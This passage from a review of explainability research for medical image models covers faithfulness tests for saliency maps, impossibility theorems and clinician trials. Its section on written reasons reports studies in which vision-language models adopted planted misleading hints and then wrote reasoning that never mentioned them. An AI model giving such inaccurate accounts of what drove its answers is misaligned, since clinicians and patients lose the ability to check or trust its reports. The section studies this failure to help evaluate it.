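Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify 3D breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The public dataset contained 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and they kept 116 for testing. They produced seven kinds of attribution map and hid each scan's patches 5% at a time, recording the model's confidence after each step.

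They hid patches in four ways. Black patches had brightness values ten standard deviations below the average and white patches ten above, both beyond anything in the test scans. Minimum-intensity patches took the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking blocked the patches inside the transformer so that the rest of the calculation could not use them. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and for four methods that draw a separate map for each class.

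| Order of hiding | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the margin was 0.176. A hospital would conclude from the first test that Grad-CAM maps of this model are worthless, and from the second that they identify patches the model relies on.

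Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two tests. Almost all of the difference came from the random order, which scored 0.355 with black patches and 0.512 with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches were so unlike real scans that they disrupted the model wherever they fell. Hiding unimportant tissue then lowered the model's confidence nearly as fast as hiding a tumour, so no map could do much better than the random order. If a vendor had reported only Grad-CAM's score of 0.347, the hospital could not have detected this.

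Attention masking is the most principled of the four methods because it removes a patch without replacing it, but it works only for transformers. A convolutional network such as CheXNet needs a value at every position, so its testers have to choose values to fill a removed patch.

Other choices also changed the ranking. Over the first 30% of steps, which cover the regions a doctor would notice most, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 to 0.117). Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), where a random order scored 0.505. Methods based on attention alone draw the same map for every class, so for a fairer comparison Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each gradient method's maps across the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion score to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 of plain attention rollout. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come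 from being given the class to explain.

The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others, yet Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods overall.

The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly and detected 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a map is faithful if it reflects what the model does, even if the model is weak. This is correct, but they concede that the ranking of methods might differ for a stronger model. The study also covers only one dataset and one architecture, so it is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is the right choice elsewhere. These limits matter less for its warning about replacement methods, because one clear case is enough to show that the choice of replacement method can reverse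 a verdict.

### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a new network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones did not. The training is repeated five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels removed, so the test takes a lot of computing.

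Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods did little better in this benchmark than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives an example from a collection of small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, while with Grad-CAM and several other methods it fell much sooner.

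Such results are weaker evidence about the original network than they seem. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it shows which pixels are informative in the dataset more than which ones a particular model used. For example, a faithful map of the pneumonia network highlights the scanner mark. When the tester removes the mark from every film, the new network learns to recognise cloudy lungs instead and does almost as well, so the faithful map appears to have failed. The ROAR paper also notes that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

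The gaps can also reveal the correct label. If the pixels removed from each photograph using a map form the exact silhouette of a bird, the new network can recognise the bird by the shape of the hole. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises this objection but also uses the test.

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022 to avoid these problems. It fills each missing pixel with a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to see, and then tests the original network without retraining it. Skipping the retraining saves a lot of computation and means the test measures the model that the map is supposed to explain.

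But both tests favour blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). The study of small photographs had already found a sign of this. Its own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but performed similarly once the researchers smoothed its maps. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so a coarse method such as Grad-CAM may owe part of its good record in these tests to its coarseness.

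### Images with known causes

Researchers who make the images themselves can control what a network has to rely on. The two-object images in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* are a simple case. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, uses more elaborate images: computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species that differ in parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The program can redraw a bird without its beak and leave everything else unchanged. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird is not new to the network. A tester can then remove each part and compare the drop in the network's score with the importance the saliency map gives that part.

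FunnyBirds thus removes most of the doubt about replacement methods. But its cartoon birds have crisp, separate parts, while pneumonia appears as a haze, so a method that works on the birds could still fail on X-rays.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for real X-rays in which the cause of a model's answer was known. They asked six vision-language models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. They then used an image-editing program to remove the finding from the region that experts had marked. If the model's answer changed, they edited everything outside the region instead, and kept the question only if the answer stayed the same. The remaining 3,940 cases gave good evidence that the model relied on the marked region.

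This makes localisation at least roughly a fair test, and the existing methods did badly. Xiong and colleagues measured the area shared by the map and the expert's box as a percentage of the total area that either covered. When the models answered directly, Grad-CAM averaged 34%, 9% and 20% on the three collections of X-rays, and integrated gradients averaged 12%, 9% and 13%. One attention method covered nearly all of every marked region, but only because it highlighted almost the whole film. Tuning the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted roughly doubled the overall average for integrated gradients, from 13% to 26%.

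Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, averaged 38%. It divides the chest into 11 named regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, blanks out each one and reports the region or group of regions that matters most. The benchmark suits this design because it includes only cases where the model relied on a region that experts had marked as showing the finding. MedFocus has no region for a scanner mark in the corner, and it returns the whole image if no named region matters enough.

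Researchers can rarely establish the cause this way. Only 2.3% of the questions passed the filtering for one general model, and 4.9% for its medically trained version. The benchmark provides no evidence about maps for the other questions, including all those the models answered wrongly.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a map can show in principle when the method that produces it is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the total change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

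A network whose only input is the brightness of one pixel shows the problem. If the baseline is black (0) and the actual brightness is 0.8, completeness fixes the pixel's contribution at F(0.8) − F(0), where F is the network's output. One such network might output 0.50 at every brightness. Another might output 0.50 at 0, fall to 0.10 at 0.6, and climb steeply through 0.50 at 0.8. The pixel's contribution is zero in both, so the contributions alone can't distinguish the network that ignores brightness from the one that responds strongly to small changes around 0.8.

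Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any number of inputs. Choose any behaviour near the image and any value for the contribution, and some network has both. They treat the reader of a map as someone running a statistical test to decide, for example, whether a network ignores a watermark on an X-ray. The test's specificity is the share of watermark-ignoring networks that it correctly clears, and its sensitivity is the share of watermark-using networks that it detects, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

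specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test correctly clears 70% of the networks that ignore the watermark, the highest detection rate that can be guaranteed for networks that use it is 30%, the same as random guessing would achieve.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the networks are flexible enough to have any behaviour of interest near the image and a shape made of two straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and the methods work for them.

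The proof also concerns the worst case. Networks trained on real images might rarely behave that way, so the theorem alone does not prove that a particular map is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on three standard image collections. They used each method to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. On images, every method was close to random guessing, including plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. On tables of data, some of the simpler methods did much better than chance.

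These experiments changed one pixel at a time, by between a hundredth and half of its range, but few radiologists would ask about a single pixel. The proof extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments did not test maps of whole regions. Scoring pixels in groups may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar impossibility for very simple functions with a few correlated features, and shows that scoring such features as a group can avoid it.

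Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice is to decide exactly what to find out about the model and then query it repeatedly. To learn whether a pixel matters, a tester changes it at random n times and checks whether the output moves by more than ε. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the pixel, and δ is the largest change of interest, this test never raises a false alarm and has

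sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the bracketed term is 0.6, so five queries are enough to detect at least 92% of the networks that use the pixel. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to reach a sensitivity above 90%. A developer who already suspects the scanner mark can learn a lot with far fewer queries by blanking out the whole mark on a few hundred films and comparing the scores.

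### Do written reasons reflect what drove the answer?

Vision-language models can state their reasons in words. Researchers test whether these are the real reasons by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, either as marks on the image or as a sentence in the question. If a model answers correctly without the hint and switches to the suggested answer with it, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

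Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, ran this test on several models. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctly named the colour of a polygon in 50 pictures. When the researchers added misleading marks to those pictures, the model chose the colour they suggested in 44 of them. In 40 of those 44, it never mentioned the marks in its reasoning and wrote as if it had seen the wrong colour.

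Adding a misleading sentence as well raised the number of wrong answers to 49, but only six explanations now failed to mention either hint. Most were still incomplete, as 35 mentioned only the sentence and just eight mentioned the marks. Counting only silent errors would make the model look better even though it made more mistakes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Balasubramanian and colleagues that found a similar pattern, with models' explanations mentioning subtle biases in images less often than explicit ones in text. An explanation may therefore be least reliable about visual causes, which are what a radiologist most needs to know.

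Results varied among models from the large AI companies. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna chose the suggested wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned the hints. On the polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the suggested wrong answer in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a hint every time. The samples are small and the procedures differed, so these figures are not a basis for ranking the companies.

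Asking for better explanations did not reliably help. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe its visual evidence and mention any hints, its silent errors on 40 polygon pictures fell from six to none, but it still gave the suggested wrong answer on 39 of them. On photographs with altered colours, such errors rose from 83% to 95%.

Another experiment tests whether editing a model's written reasoning changes its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) had two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, answer questions about X-rays and other scans. Another model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, so that it implied a different answer. When the researchers inserted the edited text as the model's own earlier words, the answer changed to match in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6%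 for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered very few answers.

The models' reasoning often affected their answers, but in over a quarter of cases for one model and over a third for the other, the answer did not follow the reasoning. Both models responded least to changes between left and right, and a left-right error could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

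Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading pictures together with the reasoning it had written for the unaltered versions, and it got 30 of 50 right. It got 38 right when they replaced the reasoning with only a suggestion of its earlier answer, and one right when they kept the reasoning but removed whatever identified the answer. A model that responds to its written reasoning may therefore be responding mainly to the answer in it.

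The two kinds of experiment measure different things, so a written reason can do well in one and badly in the other. A scanner mark could lead a model to write "the lower left lung is hazy", and those words could then lead it to answer "pneumonia". Editing the sentence would change the answer, which shows that the sentence affected it, but the explanation would still omit the scanner mark. Bhowal and colleagues describe a 2025 study of chest X-rays by Moll and colleagues, who planted fake radiologists' opinions, leaked answers and boxes drawn on the image as hints. Text hints changed the explanations more than visual ones did, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

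### The minimum evidence for a claim of faithfulness

The same method can do well on one model and badly on another, as Grad-CAM did on the breast scans and in Xiong and colleagues' X-ray benchmark. A vendor should therefore claim faithfulness only for a particular method applied to a particular model, and should repeat the test after retraining the model. Showing that highlighted regions matter more than other regions of the same size is a start, but if the test uses only one method of replacing regions, that method could create or hide the difference. For an X-ray model, the vendor should supply at least four kinds of evidence.

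| Evidence | What the vendor does | Result that counts against the map |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | Hides regions in the map's order and in many random orders | The map's order lowers the score no faster than a random one |
| Several replacement methods | Repeats the comparison with black, blurred and neighbour-filled regions, and with attention masking if the model is a transformer | The map beats the random order with only one of them |
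| Randomised model | Redraws the maps after replacing the trained weights with random ones | The maps hardly change |
| Planted cause | Trains a copy of the model on films in which only pneumonia patients have a small added mark | The copy relies on the mark, but the maps highlight the lung |

In the last test, the vendor must first confirm that the copy uses the mark, by adding the mark to healthy films and checking that the pneumonia score rises. The copy is a different network from the one the hospital will use, so success shows only that the method can expose this kind of cause in this kind of model. Failure is a strong reason not to show the method's maps to doctors.

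Written reasons need equivalent tests. The vendor can plant misleading hints in the text or the image and count, separately for each type, how often the model follows the hint and how often it appears in the explanation. The vendor can also change one clinical detail in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly, using a harmless rewording as the control.

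## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

A map can pass all of these tests without helping a radiologist judge which flags to trust. An explanation helps her if she makes more right decisions with it than with the model's prediction alone. Ideally, she accepts more of the correct outputs and rejects more of the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance.

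The table gives invented figures for 100 chest X-rays. A model classifies each X-ray as showing pneumonia or not, and 80 of its classifications are correct. A doctor then accepts or rejects each one.

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Correct outputs rejected (under-reliance) | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (over-reliance) | 10 | 14 |
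| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Right decisions in total | 78 | 82 |

The explanation raises the doctor's total of correct decisions from 78 to 82, but only because she now accepts almost everything the model suggests. She catches six of the model's errors instead of ten. A hospital that looked only at total accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanation had made her better at catching the model's errors.

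A trial that compares doctors who see a model's predictions and explanations with doctors who have no model can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

### Birds, foxes and dogs

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies with 950 online participants to test four methods of explaining a model's predictions. Two of the methods produce heatmaps (Grad-CAM and BagNet) and two use prototypes (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree). In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of a model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted species so that people had to use the explanation.

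| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed (%) | Wrong predictions that people believed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. One of the two prototype models had the largest difference and the other had the smallest, so these results do not favour prototypes or heatmaps as a group.

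In another task, people saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model's prediction was right, people with Grad-CAM maps succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet. When the model was wrong, success with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, although 53.6% of the time people could still tell which species the model had chosen. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the model had predicted, but almost no idea of whether the prediction was right.

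Kim and colleagues could not include a group that saw the prediction alone, because participants would have had nothing to judge without a species name. They also simplified the prototype explanations after pilot studies, for example by showing people ProtoTree's earlier decisions and asking them to make only the last two themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to such simplifications, arguing that hiding the similarity scores and grouping prototypes by class misrepresents how these models decide. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that complexity is a real drawback of an explanation, so removing it biases the comparison in favour of complex methods.

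Five years before the study of foundation models described earlier, Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their 1,150 online participants studied images with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for new images without seeing any explanation. While studying the first images, some participants also saw attribution maps, others saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the model.

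The maps helped people predict the output of a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people who had studied no maps. Some maps also helped, though less, with a model that identified the plant family of a leaf. But none of the six methods helped with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

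Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because of the limit Rudin described. A highlighted ear, for example, does not show whether the network responded to its length, shape or colour. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Maps that did well on the deletion test were no more useful to people than other maps, and perhaps slightly less useful.

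Neither experiment compared people's decisions with those they would have made from the prediction alone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) made that comparison in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 lay people a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw an attribution map, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. Another group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the network.

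| What people saw besides the label | Everyday photographs, accuracy (%) | Dog breeds, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation, a masking method | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday photographs, similar images worked significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the similar images or the masking method than with confidence alone. Most people can see whether a bird resembles three lorikeets, but with two similar breeds of terrier they may see a resemblance whether or not the label is right.

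These figures come from a deliberately difficult set in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered images in the proportions found in the original collections. For everyday photographs, the estimates were about 85% when people saw only the network's confidence and up to 89% when they saw heatmaps. Maps of prominent objects, which don't explain the network, helped about as much as the other maps, so the gain probably came from directing people's attention to the object.

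### Chest X-rays

The largest clinical experiment tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers chose at random which participants also saw heatmaps.

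| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps (points) | Change in accuracy with heatmaps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

These changes are measured against clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without a model. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than without the model.

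The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its maps showed the bias by highlighting signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the map highlighted areas outside the lungs. To recognise the bias from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the bones are highlighted, realise that a network can estimate age from them, and conclude that the score is weak evidence about the lungs. Many of these clinicians were not radiologists, and they also had to consider the patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

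Prinster and colleagues tested radiologists and other doctors in *Care to Explain?* (2024). The doctors first looked at each chest X-ray without help, then saw simulated AI advice and an explanation, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, told Applied Radiology in *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that both groups tended to trust the advice more quickly when the explanation was specific to the image, whether or not the advice was right. Quicker trust saves time when the advice is right but leaves less time to notice a mistake.

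Heatmaps may have no effect in a busy hospital. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one study, 45 emergency doctors received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 during routine work. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

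### Skin lesions

Some experiments on skin cancer had better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians used a system designed to mark exactly where the signs that dermatologists look for appear. The explanations significantly increased the clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), accuracy was significantly higher with explanations than with predictions alone. The benefit was unrelated to the dermatologists' level of experience.

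Xu and colleagues reported a different result for clinicians in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by similar images, heatmaps, or written explanations from a language model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) says that clinicians, who listed the possible diagnoses for each skin condition, did best with the prediction alone. Lay people, who judged whether moles were cancerous, became more accurate with every kind of explanation, largely because they deferred to the model.

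These results are compatible. Marking a recognised sign of melanoma gives a dermatologist a specific claim to check, which a heatmap or a general paragraph may not. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because confirming one disease is easier than listing several. Neither result justifies a rule that dermatologists should always or never see explanations.

The written explanations were the most worrying because they raised lay people's confidence even when the model was wrong. People often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones, and vague reasons are hard to disprove. The written reasons of vision-language models also often omit what drove the answer, so a patient who asks such a model about a mole could end up confident but wrong about both the mole and how the model reached its answer.

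### Brain scans

The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a trial on bleeding in the brain. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reported the trial in October, and the primary paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The trial's design and participants match those of a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. In both accounts, 50 radiologists and 75 other doctors or trainees read 50 head CT scans three times: without a model, with a model's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The model's advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

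Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who is right 80% of the time without help, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But this figure overstates the benefit of the annotations, because it compares annotated advice with no advice, and so includes the benefit of the prediction, and because it leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong.

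Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This is partly due to the study's design, which gave readers four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. In the table of 100 films, the doctor with the prediction alone rejects only 15% of the 80 correct outputs and accepts half of the 20 wrong ones, but she still makes more mistakes from under-reliance (12) than from over-reliance (10). Hospitals should expect the same pattern with any fairly accurate model.

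*Calibrating Reliance* describes a similar problem among more than 300 medical professionals who read knee scans, spinal X-rays and other tests. They made their own diagnosis before they saw the model's. The model's advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice hurt their performance more.

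An earlier experiment isolated the effect of explanations more clearly. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without a model, then with its predictions, and finally with attribution maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it only to 88.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant and that practice on the same scans could have inflated. When the maps led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

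### Are examples and concepts better than maps?

Ud Din and colleagues found that 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured clinicians' decisions reported a benefit. This count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes the neurosurgeons, whose improvement came almost entirely from the model's predictions. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

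Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians' decisions safer, for example by including cases that the model had got wrong. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that reported harm, ten clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. In a further experiment, covering 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. The review excluded this experiment because people had drawn the explanations by hand.

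In both studies that reported a benefit, clinicians had to compare alternatives. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and a system that shows such cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think comparison works because the doctor has to weigh the options instead of looking passively at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but the groups were very small and the gain was modest.

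In the largest direct comparison of explanation types, with 118 participants, counterfactual images produced more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of attribution map. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust in an explanation can increase over-reliance. For prostate MRI scans, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, whereas seven radiologists in another study read scans more accurately with explanations based on clinical concepts. The two studies also differed in design, so the concepts may not be the only reason for the better result.

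Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested prototypes in a small clinical study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, which asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with a model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw prototypes. Some sonographers, however, did worse with the prototypes than without them.

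Information about the model's reliability may help more than an account of its reasoning. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) gave 272 people one of five kinds of information about a model's performance. People made better decisions when they knew how the model had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident and wrong, but not when they knew only its overall accuracy. Those who improved did not report understanding the system any better. This supports those who prefer proof of performance to explanations, provided the proof concerns cases like the one in front of the doctor.

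### Why the results differ

The share of wrong outputs can decide whether the same explanation appears to help. In the table of 100 films, the explanation made the doctor accept 95% of correct outputs instead of 85%, and 70% of wrong outputs instead of 50%. Her accuracy rose because the model was right 80% of the time. If it were right only half the time and she behaved the same way, her accuracy would fall from 67.5% to 62.5%. The break-even point is where the gain on correct outputs equals the loss on wrong ones:

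0.10 × p = 0.20 × (1 − p), so p = 2/3

where p is the share of outputs that are correct. An explanation that merely makes people more trusting will therefore look good in a trial with 20% wrong advice and bad in one with 50%. Real users may also grow more suspicious as they notice more errors, which this calculation ignores.

Trials need some wrong outputs to measure over-reliance, but they often include far more than a hospital would see. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six readers received wrong advice in 30% of cases. The researchers caution that the experiment shows how people can be misled and does not estimate how often this happens in screening. A hospital can avoid this problem by separately measuring how often readers accept correct and wrong outputs, then weighting each rate by the share of such outputs it expects.

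Expertise matters because people who are less accurate than the model can improve just by agreeing with it. If a trainee reads 60 of 100 scans correctly and the model reads 80, she gains 20 correct answers by accepting all of the model's, but then nobody catches its 20 errors. This helps explain why the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study gained from every explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier chest X-ray trial, which suggested that emergency and internal medicine doctors may benefit more than radiologists. But the benefit did not depend on experience among the dermatologists, so expertise cannot explain every difference.

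Checking an explanation also takes time. Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies took 13.6 minutes on average with ProtoPNet and 6.9 with Grad-CAM. On the brain scans, even correct annotated advice saved less than two seconds per scan, which was not statistically significant. A doctor with many patients waiting may skip the check but still gain confidence from the explanation. Xu and colleagues found that people relied on the model more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view, so a hospital could have its doctors record an opinion first. That would take more time, and might make them slower to accept good advice that contradicts their opinion.

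The best predictor of whether an explanation helps may be whether it is easier to check than the diagnosis is to make. When an annotation marks a possible bleed, a radiologist can look at that spot and see whether there is blood. But if a map highlights bones on the X-ray of a patient with suspected pneumonia, confirming that the bones are there doesn't tell her whether the patient has pneumonia. This idea also fits Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, in which seeing similar images helped people with familiar objects but hurt their performance with dog breeds.

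An explanation that a doctor can check in this way may help even if it is unfaithful, but only where the model has marked something. If the model misses a bleed, the unmarked scan may reassure her.

### People who review face matches

None of these experiments tested officers who review face matches. The closest is Kim and colleagues' task with four possible species, which resembles choosing from a list of candidates. But one of the four species was always correct, whereas a police list may not include the culprit.

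Attribution maps may not help an officer, because a map for an innocent lookalike could highlight the same eyes and jaw as a map for the culprit. Maps failed in this situation with the two kinds of fox. Highlighting a resemblance might make a wrong match more convincing. However, a map that highlighted a hat or a shadow could give the officer a good reason to reject the match.

A police force could test this before buying such a tool. Officers would review lists made from real surveillance images, some with the culprit and some without. The force would randomly assign officers to see only the scores, the scores with maps, or the scores with the software's error rate on photographs of similar quality. The most important result would be how often each group picked an innocent person when the culprit was not on the list.

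## Whether opacity hides errors and slows research

Researchers who build image models have their own reasons to want to understand them, apart from any duty to patients or suspects. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, argued that unless researchers know why convolutional networks perform so well, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". If they were right, opacity limits accuracy in the long run, even if the most accurate network today is a black box. Opacity may also hide errors, because a network can pass a test by relying on something in the test images that will be missing elsewhere.

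### Redesigning a network after looking inside

Zeiler and Fergus examined the network design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They ran the network's layers in reverse to turn a feature map's activity back into pixels, which showed what pattern in the image had activated it. The resulting pictures revealed two faults. The filters in the first layer responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained false patterns, because the first layer moved its filters across the image four pixels at a time and skipped too much detail. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time.

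The new network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for the researchers' copy of the original, a difference of 16 images per 1,000.

Other changes helped about as much and needed no pictures. Widening three of the middle layers lowered the error rate to 16.0%, and combining six networks lowered it to 14.7%. A systematic search through filter sizes might also have found the better ones. Before anyone had seen these pictures, the 2012 winners' networks had already reached an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the best entry of any other kind. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) nevertheless repeats the claim that a lack of understanding held networks back before 2013.

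### The tag on the horse photographs

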